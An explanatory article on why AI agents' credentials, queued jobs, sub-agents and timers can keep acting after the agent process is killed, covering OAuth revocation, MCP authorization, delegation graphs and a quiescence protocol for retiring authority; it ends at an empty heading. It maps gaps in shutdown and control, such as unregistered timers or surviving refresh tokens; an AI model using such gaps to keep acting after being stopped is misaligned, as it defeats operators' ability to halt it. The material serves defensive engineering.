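# Emergency shutdown of AI agents when their credentials outlive the process

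## How an AI agent is given permission to act

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other systems, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or deploying code. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act with limited human supervision. Other systems carry out an agent's requests because it presents a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof that a caller may act, such as a token, key or certificate. A credential holder's authority is what a system will let it do at a given moment.

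Ending the agent process, the running program that calls the model and carries out its actions, is the obvious way to stop an agent quickly, but it may well leave something that can still act in the agent's name. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in a preprint, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, that seeing a process end shows only that that one process has ended; a token, a queued job or a sub-agent may remain active. Authority that remains usable after the agent process has ended is residual authority. How much remains depends a good deal on how the agent got its permissions.

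### Model, program, tools

An agent consists of a model, a program around the model, and the tools that the program can call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how these work together. The program gives the model a list of tools, and the model returns a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments. The program executes the call and passes back the result, which the model uses to choose what to do next. Booth and colleagues draw the same loop in their draft, with the agent and the model as separate components.

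In this arrangement, the model proposes actions and the program holds the credentials. Switching off the model therefore prevents new decisions, but the program still holds every credential.

Some credentials are held outside the agent's program. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South (2025) judged the leading protocol for this purpose in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. An MCP client inside the agent's program talks to an MCP server, which provides access to the tool. Authorization is optional under the July 2026 revision of the protocol's rules (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Where a deployment supports it, a client that connects over HTTP should obtain tokens through the OAuth standard. A server that communicates over the local machine's standard input and output should instead take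 its credentials from its environment, in practice often from a variable someone has set on that machine.

The MCP server may then have to log in to a platform behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised this second login, which often relied on custom code. A single tool call can therefore depend on one credential in the agent's program and another on a server that a different company runs, and ending the agent process does not affect the second.

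### Keys, accounts and tokens

The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. Anyone who has the string can use the access it grants. Surapani and colleagues observe that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who has taken over its program. The key usually covers a whole account or service, and someone has to cancel it by hand.

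A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and the program logs in with a key, certificate or token. Companies have long used these accounts for software that does the same job on the same resources every day. They suit AI agents less well because an agent chooses its operations as it works. The person who sets up the account cannot know in advance which permissions a task will need, so the easy solution is to grant broad permissions that stay in force between tasks.

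OAuth was designed partly to let users cut off one application without cutting off the rest. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that people used to give one application access to another by handing over their password. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. To shut out one application, the user had to change the password, which shut out all the others too.

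Under OAuth, the application receives an access token instead of the password. The token is a string that represents a specific scope (the actions and resources it covers) and lifetime. The issuer is the server that grants the token and can revoke it, which means cancelling it before it expires. The resource server receives the agent's request and decides whether to accept the token. In MCP, the MCP server is the resource server.

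The issuer may also give the client a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client sends only to the issuer and never to the resource server. When an access token expires, the client uses the refresh token to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one.

Ordinary applications can often do without refresh tokens, because the user is there to log in again. An agent may keep working long after the user's last interaction with it, and Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, regards refresh tokens as particularly important for such agents. Refresh tokens also matter in a shutdown, because they let an agent regain access without the user. If a responder cancels only the current access token, and the issuer doesn't cancel the refresh token with it, the holder can use the refresh token to get a new access token.

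### From a user's consent to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise some documents on a company file server, and the assistant has no access yet. Under the MCP rules, the grant goes roughly like this:

1. The client asks the MCP server for the documents without a token. The server refuses. Its refusal can name the scope that the client needs, say `files:read`, and tells the client where to look up the issuer.
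2. The client finds the issuer and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The client opens the issuer's page in the user's browser, specifying which server the token is for. It also sends a fingerprint of a one-time secret, and keeps the secret itself back.
4. The user logs in at the issuer and approves the request. The issuer sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client never sees the user's password.
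5. The client sends the code and the one-time secret to the issuer, and receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token. Someone who had intercepted the code alone could not have made this exchange.
6. The client makes the tool call with the access token attached. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it for this server, and then serves the request.

Every later HTTP request must include the token. The user took part in one of the six steps, and the model took part in none. The last step checks the token without checking whether the program that first obtained it is still running.

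The grant can also grow. If the assistant later tries to save a file, the server refuses again and names the missing scope, `files:write`. Under the MCP rules, the client then asks for a new token covering everything it had previously requested plus the new scope, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. This is sensible for the user, but by the time somebody stops the agent, it may have more permissions than the first consent screen listed.

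### Whose name is on the request

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform the requested action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. A system can identify an agent correctly and still let it do something its user never intended. For example, a scope such as `email.send` permits sending email but does not specify the recipients or the task.

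Weak authentication makes an agent harder to shut down, because a responder has to find the right agent before cutting it off. South considers the client ID, often the only identifier an agent has, too uninformative for this. With dynamic registration, one way of issuing client IDs, any program could obtain an ID with no link to an accountable person or organisation. The July 2026 MCP rules deprecate this method but keep it for older issuers.

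Agents differ, too, in whose identity they use, and the difference largely decides how much damage a shutdown does to bystanders.

An agent with its own identity can act on its own behalf, and OAuth has a separate grant type for this that involves no user. It can also act for a user by delegation, in which the user passes it some of their authority. South describes a token for delegation that names the user in one field and the agent in another, so the resource server and anyone who reads its logs can tell the two apart. In principle, a responder can withdraw the agent's access and leave the user's in place.

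An agent that borrows a user's identity works with the user's own password or logged-in session. The typical example is an agent that operates a web browser as a person would. According to South's white paper, agents often act in ways that outside services cannot distinguish from the user. The responder may have to end the user's sessions or change the password to cut such an agent off at the service, which is the problem OAuth was meant to solve.

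Programs that share a service account or key look like a single program to outside systems. Surapani and colleagues warn about "shadow" agents, which employees run without registering them. These agents may use shared keys, and the systems they call may receive only a generic key. Revoking that key would stop the agent and everything else that depends on the key. Responders would probably hesitate to do that, especially if nobody has a list of what else uses it.

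None of this is settled practice. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys for agents, and how they should handle delegation from a user. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as soliciting comments.

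### Four ways to stop an agent

A single "stop" button on a control panel could do any of four things, and doing one does not do the others. The first three rows of the table follow Zhu and Wang's comparison, and the last follows South.

| Act | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a task | The system running the task accepted or attempted a change in its status | The underlying work, and whatever it has already set going elsewhere |
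| Ending a process | One observed program has ended | Credentials, remote tasks, timers, queued jobs |
| Revoking a credential | The issuer no longer honours one named credential | Other credentials derived from it, cached approvals, work already accepted |
| Deleting an identity | The agent's account no longer exists in the central directory | Permissions in any system that the deletion has not reached |

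Cancellation is the weakest of these, and its name is probably the most misleading. Under the timeout rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that has waited too long should cancel the request and stop waiting, which over HTTP means closing the connection where it expected the response. Whether the work also stops depends on the tool. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation for its Ruby software kit describes cancellation as cooperative. The kit does not forcibly terminate a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether it should exit early. If the tool returns a result after the cancellation, the server suppresses the response. The operator therefore receives no response in either case and cannot infer from this that the tool stopped before it did its work.

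Other cancel commands come with similar guarantees. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling a task under a protocol for communication between agents, says that developers should expect no further updates about the task, "if supported". Updates could also stop because the task has finished.

Ending the process is more definite than revocation or deletion, and the operator can usually confirm it on their own machine. Revocation and deletion depend on other people's systems and are easily confused. Revocation cancels a credential but can leave the agent's registration in place, along with the trust that other systems have placed in it. South regards such an identity as a dormant threat and recommends deleting it when an agent is compromised or reaches the end of its life. South proposes doing this with a delete command in SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create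 and remove employees' accounts across many systems. The extension of SCIM to agents was still experimental when South wrote, and deletion is of little use unless it reaches every connected system.

Surapani and colleagues instead propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that nobody confuses revoking with deleting and the audit records survive. The two recommendations are compatible if an organisation keeps those records outside the account it deletes. In an emergency, though, suspending the identity first has little downside, while deleting it before anyone has recorded its permissions may destroy the only evidence of them.

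### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Most research on shutting down agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is in preprints. The protocol standards are older and more settled, but they specify what a conforming system must do and don't show how many systems conform. Researchers can use formal models to prove that a shutdown procedure leaves no residual authority, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Zhu and Wang's guarantee, for example, covers only registered systems whose handling of authority the procedure can fully account for.

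Experiments can show that an action still goes through after an agent is stopped in a particular set-up, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. Incident reports come closer to ordinary use, but they cover only cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and the company involved often writes them. Studies of logs examine whether responders can work out afterwards what an agent was permitted to do and who gave it permission. Design documents describe how a kill switch, an emergency control meant to stop an agent, should behave. Surveys mostly collect what organisations believe they could do in an emergency, and legal rules set out what they must be able to do. Both can differ from what happens when somebody uses the kill switch.

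## Why an agent's credentials still work after its process ends

The issuer and the resource server decide whether an agent's credentials are valid, without involving the computer that runs the agent. South treats an agent that calls outside services as an ordinary client application, so rules that engineers wrote for web and mobile applications about a decade ago determine what happens to its tokens after someone kills it.

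*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) requires an issuer to check a token before confirming that it is valid. The issuer must check, where applicable, that the token has not expired, that its validity period has begun, that nobody has revoked it, that any signature on it is genuine, and that it can be used at the server making the request. None of these checks concerns the program that obtained the token.

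*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a client can send to ask the issuer to cancel a token, for instance when the user logs out or uninstalls the application. Its purpose is to prevent the abuse of "abandoned tokens", which stay valid without the user's knowledge. An agent can send this request before it exits if it shuts down in an orderly way, but not if an operator kills its process by force. The standard gives the issuer no way to detect that the process has ended.

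A responder can't easily send the revocation request in the agent's place. The request must contain the token, and the issuer refuses it unless the token belongs to the client making the request. Many clients must also prove their identity with a secret. A responder who kills the process first may destroy the only easily accessible copy of the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow for the user to revoke the grant and for the issuer to cancel tokens on its own to counter a threat. How a responder triggers either of these depends on the issuer's product.

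*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard command that an incident-management tool would use to ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before granting more. The proposal is a draft, and its February 2026 version carried an expiry date of 29 August. Using the command to stop an agent would also affect everything else the user has connected through that issuer.

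The issuer's reply to a revocation request can also mislead. Under the 2013 standard, the issuer returns the same success code (HTTP 200) whether it has revoked the token or doesn't recognise the string as a valid token. This is reasonable for routine cleanup, since an invalid token doesn't need revoking. But a responder who pastes in a truncated token could get the success code while the real token stays valid. A "service unavailable" reply (503) is clearer, because the client must then assume that the token still exists, and may retry the request later.

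### Signed tokens and looked-up tokens

How soon a revocation takes effect depends mostly on how the resource server checks the token. There are two common designs.

A signed token, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), contains details such as the issuer's name, the scope and the expiry time. The issuer signs these with a private key, and the resource server checks the signature with the matching public key. Once the resource server has the public key, it can accept or refuse the token without contacting the issuer, which saves a network request on every call and keeps the service working when the issuer is down. A server that works this way is called self-checking below.

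The alternative is a token that only points to a record at the issuer. The resource server has to send the token to the issuer to check it. In Richer's protocol, the reply has one required field, `active`, which is true or false. The issuer may add the scope, the client, the user who gave permission and the expiry time.

Revocation changes the issuer's record. A server that looks tokens up will get `false` at its next lookup and refuse the request. A self-checking server never reads the record, and because revocation doesn't change the token's signature or expiry time, the server still accepts it. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that revoking such a token immediately requires further communication between the issuer and the resource server, for which no standard existed in 2013. Without that communication, the token works until it expires.

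Richer's protocol also works with signed tokens, so a server could check signatures itself for routine reads and ask the issuer before it deletes data or moves money. A responder therefore can't tell from the format alone how long an agent's tokens will keep working, and needs to know how each resource server checks them.

Looking tokens up may not reveal a revocation immediately, since few services want to contact the issuer on every tool call. Richer allows the resource server to cache the issuer's reply, but warns that a revoked token may still work during that time. The server must not keep the reply past the token's expiry time, if the reply includes one, and a highly sensitive service can turn caching off altogether, which increases traffic. Between these limits, the designer chooses how long to cache the reply. The issuer can also add a delay. Lodderstedt and colleagues require it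 to cancel the token immediately, but concede that some of its servers may hear of the cancellation before others. They ask implementers to keep this gap small but set no maximum.

### Expiry, lookup and pushed events

Expiry is the only one of the three ways to end a token's use that doesn't require anyone to send a message, so it works even when the network is down or nobody has noticed a problem. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest using short-lived access tokens, renewed with a refresh token, to limit how long a revoked grant stays in use. The agent then has to return to the issuer more often, and the issuer can refuse to renew its access token.

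An agent needs a refresh token to finish a long task, and whoever holds that token can keep access after any single access token expires. South describes SPIFFE, a standard for proving which program is calling. Under SPIFFE, the infrastructure gives each program a short-lived identity and replaces it automatically. This works where one organisation controls the infrastructure, but it is harder when agents call services elsewhere, because those services cannot verify the machine an agent runs on. API keys, by contrast, often never expire.

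With lookup, the resource server queries the issuer, and its information is as current as its cache. Pushed events are messages the issuer sends to the resource server without a query. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) supplies a standard channel for them, which was missing in 2013. The receiver, here the resource server, first sets up a stream with the sender and requests particular kinds of event. It may also have to register each person or program the events will be about. The sender then delivers signed messages to an address the receiver supplied, or holds them until the receiver collects them. The framework covers "robotic principals" as well as people, so an agent can be the subject of an event.

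The channel can fail quietly in several places:

- A receiver that has not set up a stream gets no events.
- While a stream is paused, the sender should save events for later but may drop some. While it is disabled, the sender saves none.
- A sender may set an inactivity timeout, after which it can pause, disable or delete the stream. For a receiver that has events delivered to it, accepting them doesn't count as activity. It has to contact the sender's management service from time to time.
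- A sender may silently ignore a request to add a subject and still reply that all is well.

Revocations may be rare, so a working stream can be as silent as a broken one. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore let the receiver request a test event. The immediate reply shows only that the sender has sent the event or will send it at some point, so the receiver can be confident in the stream only when the event arrives.

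The framework lets each deployment decide whether an event is only information or something the receiver must act on. A resource server could therefore receive notice of a revocation, log it and keep accepting the token without breaking the standard.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events sent over these streams, which fit human users better than agents. One event signals that a session has ended, but the receiver would still have to work out which of the agent's tokens belong to that session. Another signals a change to a credential. Its listed credential types include passwords, PINs, certificates and security keys, but not API keys or OAuth tokens, although two parties can agree on further types. The framework can already identify a single JWT by its issuer and serial number, so it lacks an agreed event more than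 a way to identify the token.

Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) events record both when a change happened and when the sender wrote the message. In one of the profile's examples, the sender wrote the message 168 seconds after the session ended. The figures are invented, but they show why even "real-time" notice can involve a delay that needs measuring.

It is unclear how many of the services that agents call use these channels. The OpenID Foundation says in a press release that Apple, IBM, Okta and others have adopted the protocols, but the release doesn't mention agents' tools. The *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a July draft from the Foundation, sets the minimum features that different products need to exchange events about ended sessions and changed credentials, but doesn't require a product to support every use. Surapani and colleagues still consider it an open question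 how quickly partner organisations learn of a revocation.

### A worked timeline

Suppose an issuer gives an agent a 60-minute access token and a refresh token at 09:40. An operator kills the agent process at 09:50. At 09:52 a responder revokes the refresh token, and the issuer cancels the access token along with it. Something other than the killed process has a copy of the access token and keeps presenting it. The last row covers the case where the agent also had an API key.

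| How the server decides | Latest time it accepts the credential | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the signed token itself | 10:40 | The token expires |
| Asks the issuer on every request | 09:52, plus any delay among the issuer's servers | The revocation |
| Asks the issuer and caches a positive answer for five minutes | 09:57 | The cached answer runs out |
| Checks the signed token itself and enforces pushed events | When the event arrives, or 10:40 if it never does | The event, or expiry |
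| Accepts an API key that has no expiry | No limit | Someone revokes the key |

Killing the process at 09:50 does not change any of these times. The self-checking server keeps accepting the token for 50 minutes after the kill and 48 minutes after the revocation.

The 09:57 figure is a worst case, reached only if the server checked the token with the issuer just before 09:52 and the issuer confirmed it was valid. The agent made its last call by 09:50, so a response cached for that call would expire by 09:55. If the server still accepts the token at 09:56, someone else must have presented it after the process was killed.

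The timeline also depends on the issuer cancelling the access token when the responder revokes the refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this for issuers that can revoke access tokens, but they require issuers to support revocation only for refresh tokens. If the issuer can't revoke access tokens, a server that looks up the token will probably find it valid until 10:40, as it would if it checked the token itself. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer is allowed, but not required, to cancel the refresh token too.

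A renewal shortly before the revocation would move the times again. If someone used the refresh token at 09:51, they would have a new access token that a self-checking server accepts until 10:51. A responder often won't know when the last renewal took place, so the safe assumption is that one happened at the last possible moment. With *R* as the time of revocation, *L* as the lifetime of an access token and *C* as the length of the cache, and leaving aside delays at the issuer, the limits are:

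- for a self-checking server, *R* + *L*, which is 10:52 here;
- for a server that looks tokens up, *R* + *C* or the token's expiry, whichever comes first, which is 09:57 here.

If nobody revokes the refresh token, neither limit applies, because its holder can keep renewing.

With five-minute tokens, the formulas put the self-checking server's limit at 09:57 instead of 10:52, the same as for the server with the five-minute cache. However, an agent on an eight-hour task would need about 96 access tokens instead of eight, and would stop within minutes if the issuer went down. The earlier limit seems worth these drawbacks for an agent that can delete data or spend money.

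### Whether a token that nobody holds is harmless

A token can't do anything by itself, but if an agent's process ends while its token has 50 minutes of validity left, any other process or person with a copy can still present it.

The trouble is that the agent process is seldom the only place where a token exists. Several others may be able to present it:

- An automatic restart. Many servers run a supervisor program that starts a process again when it ends unexpectedly. If the agent saved its tokens to disk, or reads a key from a variable on the machine, the new process starts with the same credentials as the old one.
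- Anyone who can read a copy. Tokens end up in configuration files, backups and logs. Richer warns that a resource server can leave access tokens in the issuer's logs merely by asking about them, if it puts the token in the web address, and so lets issuers forbid that form of request.
- Another agent or job. The agent may have passed its token to a sub-agent, or put it into a queued job that runs an hour later. Formal models of delegation deal with this case.
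- A thief. Someone who took over the agent's program before the kill may have copied the token to another machine. The kill may even have been a response to the theft, in which case it stops the legitimate copy and leaves the stolen one.

An MCP server that logs in to a backend platform also keeps its own credentials and uses them for any caller it accepts.

The objection is right if the token existed only in the memory of the ended process and no supervisor, log, sub-agent or intruder had a copy. Nobody can then use the token, even though the issuer still lists it as valid. The objection is also right about a token that has expired everywhere.

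Ending the process can also disable copied tokens if they require proof of possession, which means the caller must show control of a secret key as well as present the token. Someone who finds such a token in a log can't use it without the key, and if the key existed only in the ended process's memory, no copy of the token will work. Surapani and colleagues list these tokens as a protection against replay. The tokens don't help if the intruder could also use the key, or if the supervisor gives the same key to the restarted process.

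During an emergency, confirming that no copies of the token exist is much harder than revoking it, and revocation disrupts little when only one agent uses the credential. But if the only copy vanished with the process, the responder no longer has the string that the standard revocation request requires. They must then revoke access through the user's grant or the issuer's own controls, or wait for the token to expire.

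### One credential, several agents

Revoking a credential that several agents share cuts off all of them. Suppose agents A, B and C all send the same API key to a database service, and A starts deleting records. The service can't distinguish the three agents' requests, so it can accept the key from all of them or from none. OAuth has the same problem if the agents share a token. The standard revocation request has two parameters, the token and an optional hint about its type, and neither can restrict the revocation to one agent.

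Agents with separate access tokens may still share a grant, for example when a user approves an assistant once and it runs as three processes. If a responder revokes the refresh token, the issuer should cancel every access token based on that grant, cutting off all three processes. An agent may also hold two grants, for example because its user connected it twice, and can keep the second after a responder revokes the first.

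The responder could give B and C a new key before revoking the old one, but agent A keeps its access until then.

It is better to give each agent its own credential before anything goes wrong. If an older service accepts only a single key, agents can still use separate credentials at a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that allows or denies each call. South describes a gateway that accepts an agent's own token and exchanges it for the service's API key. A responder can then block agent A at the gateway without changing the key. This works only if A has never had the key and can't reach the service by another path.

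### When someone steals the signing key

A thief who has the issuer's private signing key can write and sign a new token for any agent, with any scope and expiry date, without stealing an existing one. A self-checking server will accept the new token, because a valid signature is the server's evidence that a token came from the issuer.

Revoking individual tokens doesn't stop a thief who can forge them. The issuer never granted the forged token and may have no record of it. If a responder finds one and gets every server to block its serial number, the thief can forge another with a different number. Short lifetimes don't help either, because the thief chooses the lifetime of each forged token.

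Whether looking up a token exposes a forgery depends on how the issuer checks it. Richer allows an issuer to search its database for the token, or to parse a signed token and validate its signature. An issuer that searches a record of every token it has granted will not find the forged one and will report it as inactive. An issuer that validates the signature and otherwise checks only a list of revoked tokens would find nothing wrong with the forged token.

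The remedy for forged tokens is to withdraw the signing key. The issuer starts signing with a new key, and every resource server has to stop trusting the old public key. This also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key, so all affected clients need new ones, including agents that nobody meant to stop. Any server that still uses a saved copy of the old public key will continue to accept forged tokens, which may have expiry dates years away.

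## What formal models say about permission passed to other agents and jobs

Withdrawing a credential, or even the key that signed it, only affects requests that a server hasn't yet checked. Before the withdrawal, an agent may have handed its work to something that will never present that credential. Zhu and Wang open their preprint with such a case. An agent working for user A makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message on a queue. A worker, a separate program that also serves user B, will pick up the message and turn the reservation into a final action. Say the reservation is for 20 laptops and the message tells the worker to buy them.

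An operator now cancels the agent's task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent process exit. The queue accepted the message before this, so the worker can still buy the laptops even though all three steps succeeded. The worker runs on another machine and can use its own credential, and the queue may never check the agent's token again after accepting the message. How much the cancellation achieves depends on how far the task has got. The system can often discard a task that is still only a proposal, but a task under way may have passed on credentials, and one that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation takes effect.

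Zhu and Wang use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority, including child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations and retries. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a saved result can outlast the agent's access to its source, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. An issuer can revoke carriers that are credentials, but a responder has to find timers and queued messages and stop them some other way.

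The operator could shut down everything the agent has passed work to, which would stop the purchase but also the worker's jobs for user B. To avoid stopping those jobs, the operator has to know who depends on the permission they are withdrawing.

### Which agents lose their authority

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a rule for deciding which agents have authority when agents delegate to one another. The delegations form a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has delegated authority to. The graph starts from one or more roots, whose authority the other parties have agreed in advance to trust. Any other agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads from a root to it.

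Let *G* be the whole graph, reach(*G*) the set of agents that such paths lead to, and *e* the delegation to revoke. The agents to cut off are then

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

where the backslash means "without". In words, they are the agents that a root can reach in the full graph but can't reach once *e* is gone. These are also exactly the agents for which every path from a root runs through *e*. A program can find them by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without it, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents in the VERA prototype.

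Suppose a root agent A delegates to B and C, which both delegate to D. With every delegation in place, reach(*G*) is {A, B, C, D}. If the delegation from A to B is removed, the reachable set becomes {A, C, D}, because A still reaches D through C. Only B should lose its authority. A tree cascade, the usual alternative, cuts off everything below B as well, so D loses its authority even though C's delegation to it still stands.

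| Delegation revoked | Who should lose authority | Who a tree cascade cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | B | B and D |
| B to D | Nobody | D |
| A to B and A to C, together | B, C and D | B, C and D |

Software that uses the correct formula can still get the last row wrong. Revoking A to B alone cuts off only B, and revoking A to C alone cuts off only C. A program that combines those two answers would leave D running with no valid delegation behind it. Liu and colleagues simulated nearly 40,000 revocations of two to four delegations at once, and combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. They used random graphs, so the rate is weak evidence about real systems. But a responder may well revoke several delegations together, and the program should then remove all of them from the graph before it searches.

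A cascade can also cut off too few agents. If a company's agent has delegated to an agent at another company, a cascade that follows only the first company's records will miss the second agent. Liu and colleagues class this as a security failure, and treat cutting off too many agents mainly as an availability failure.

Agents with more than one source of authority don't seem rare. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 open-source applications, and 31 of the graphs had a node with more than one parent. The graphs show how a program could route its work, not what anyone had actually delegated.

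The formula assumes that either parent's delegation is enough. If company policy required both B and C to approve D's work, revoking A's delegation to B should also stop D, and the formula would give the wrong result. The formula also identifies which agents are still entitled to act, which may not be what a responder most needs to know. If an intruder had taken over B, B might have sent D harmful instructions, and it could be sensible to stop D temporarily even if C's delegation is still valid.

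Applying the formula also requires a record of the delegations. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a list of current permissions is not enough. For example, suppose that in two organisations A has delegated to B, and B to D, but in only one of them has A also delegated to D directly. The same agents have permission in both organisations. If A revokes B's delegation, however, D may continue where it has the direct delegation and must stop where it does not. For a single permission and ten agents below the root, at least 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) different sets of delegations can produce the same list of current permissions.

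Under the bounds that Choi and colleagues derive, a complete record for 1,000 agents needs about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, per permission. Storage is therefore not the obstacle, but the organisation needs to have kept the record.

### Retiring one source of authority

VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but it doesn't deal with work they have already started. In the four-agent example, D might still have a job in its queue that B sent before the revocation. Zhu and Wang's protocol covers such jobs, but it withdraws a whole root rather than a single delegation, so retiring A would cut off B, C and D.

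They call the goal root-scoped quiescence. A root is quiescent when nothing that relies on its retired authority can cause a new effect at any registered system. Each root has an epoch, a version number that only goes up, and every piece of work records the roots and epochs it relies on. If user A's grant is at epoch 7, the shutdown goes like this:

1. **Retire the epoch.** A permanent ledger marks epoch 7 as retired and moves the root to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of systems that must report back and the list of messages that agents have already sent under epoch 7.
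2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any authority under epoch 7. Moving to epoch 8 grants nothing by itself, so user A would have to approve a new grant.
3. **Install fences.** Every system where an effect could happen installs a fence, a block at the last point where it can still refuse. After that it rejects anything that relies on epoch 7.
4. **Account for every carrier.** Each one must have ended, expired, lost its ability to cause an effect, or moved to a different valid authorization. If it caused an effect before the fence went up, the provider must supply a receipt.
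5. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has its own identifier. The system it was going to must have accepted it, refused it at a fence or let it expire. An accepted message becomes a carrier at its destination, and step 4 applies to it.
6. **Combine the certificates.** Each provider signs a certificate for its own systems. A verifier checks that the certificates refer to the same retirement, cover the whole list and don't contradict each other.

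Retiring the epoch doesn't stop the laptop purchase. Suppose the ledger retires epoch 7 at 09:52 and the provider's fence goes up at 09:55. If the worker orders the laptops at 09:54, the provider can still accept the order, and must issue a receipt for it once the fence is up. The provider refuses an order placed at 09:56. Zhu and Wang's tests of late effects show the same difference. The provider decides by the sequence of events in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

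The fence has to check the authority and allow the effect in a single step, because a revocation could arrive between a separate check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes such a rule, in which a service commits a change only if a live grant covers that exact change at that moment.

Step 5 is needed because true certificates can together lead to a false conclusion. The queue might report that it is empty just after sending the message, and the worker might report that it has no jobs just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, but the purchase is still on its way. Matching individual identifiers detects the message in transit, while comparing totals might miss it because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

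### Three verdicts

The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that the certificates cover every system on the list, every fence is up, and the verifier can account for every carrier and message.
- **Not quiescent** means that the verifier has found something specific that is still open, such as the message on the queue.
- **Indeterminate** means that it has found nothing open, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

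If the message is still on the queue and the provider isn't responding, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem takes priority over missing evidence. Waiting never changes either negative verdict to "quiescent", so a system can't be judged quiescent just because it has stopped responding.

The two negative verdicts call for different responses. A "not quiescent" verdict identifies a particular job or message for the responder to close. After an "indeterminate" verdict, the responder has to get better evidence from a system or isolate it.

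### Work that someone else has also authorized

Suppose user B has independently authorized the worker to buy laptops. The worker's jobs under B's grant can continue, because they never relied on A. The job from A's agent is harder to classify, because B's grant would be enough to authorize it, but the agent used A's grant.

For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang therefore record every minimal set of grants that could authorize it and the set it actually used. The laptop job can't continue merely because B's grant exists. If it could, A's authority would survive the shutdown under B's name, which Zhu and Wang call laundering.

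To continue, the job must move explicitly to B's grant. The system makes a new authorization decision under B's current epoch, for the same operation and with no wider effects. It then replaces A's grant with B's in one step and issues a single-use receipt. If the job needed both grants from the start, it has no other grant to move to and must end or expire.

The protocol permits finding another sponsor for a stopped agent's unfinished jobs but doesn't require it. When an operator has stopped the agent for misbehaving, ending those jobs is probably wiser.

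Root-scoped quiescence resembles an older problem in computer science, detecting when a computation spread over several machines has ended. The standard test is that every process is idle and no message is in transit. Zhu and Wang borrow its treatment of messages, but the two tests can give different results. The worker may still be busy with B's jobs when A's root is quiescent, so the standard test is not met. The standard test can also be met while a timer that the agent set under A's grant is waiting to start a job at midnight, so A's authority is still usable.

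### Systems missing from the list

Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the root is quiescent whenever the verifier issues a certificate. The core of the proof is that if something used epoch 7 to cause a new effect after the certificate was issued, it must have done so at a system on the list, because the list is assumed to cover every path to an effect. But that system's fence was already up and would have blocked it.

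The argument holds only if the list of systems is complete. The verifier doesn't require a certificate from an unlisted system, so it can return "quiescent" while that system still holds a live job. If a listed system can't report its carriers, the verifier returns "indeterminate" and the responder knows where to look.

This looks like the hardest assumption to meet for AI agents, because they choose their operations as they work. An agent with general access to a computer could set a timer on an unregistered machine or open an account with a new service. Unregistered "shadow" agents would be missing from the start.

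A model can also leave out a step inside a system it does cover. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, describes making this mistake with Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages and passes them between programs. His initial model treated a revocation as complete once every Kafka server had applied it. He tested this by pausing a request just after Kafka had authorized it and releasing it after every server had applied the revocation, and Kafka still stored the message.

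The servers were refusing new requests, just as the model predicted, but the model ended before the point where Kafka writes the message. Santos-Grueiro therefore separates three claims that people tend to merge:

- Nobody can start new work with the revoked permission.
- No work that already has authorization can still cause an effect that the application rejects.
- All work has stopped.

The revocation in his Kafka test achieved only the first of these. An organisation usually needs the second as well, but can often do without the third, since harmless work may continue. He checked his proofs with software, which rules out errors of logic, but he states that the software can't detect a path he left out of the model.

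### Providers that don't cooperate

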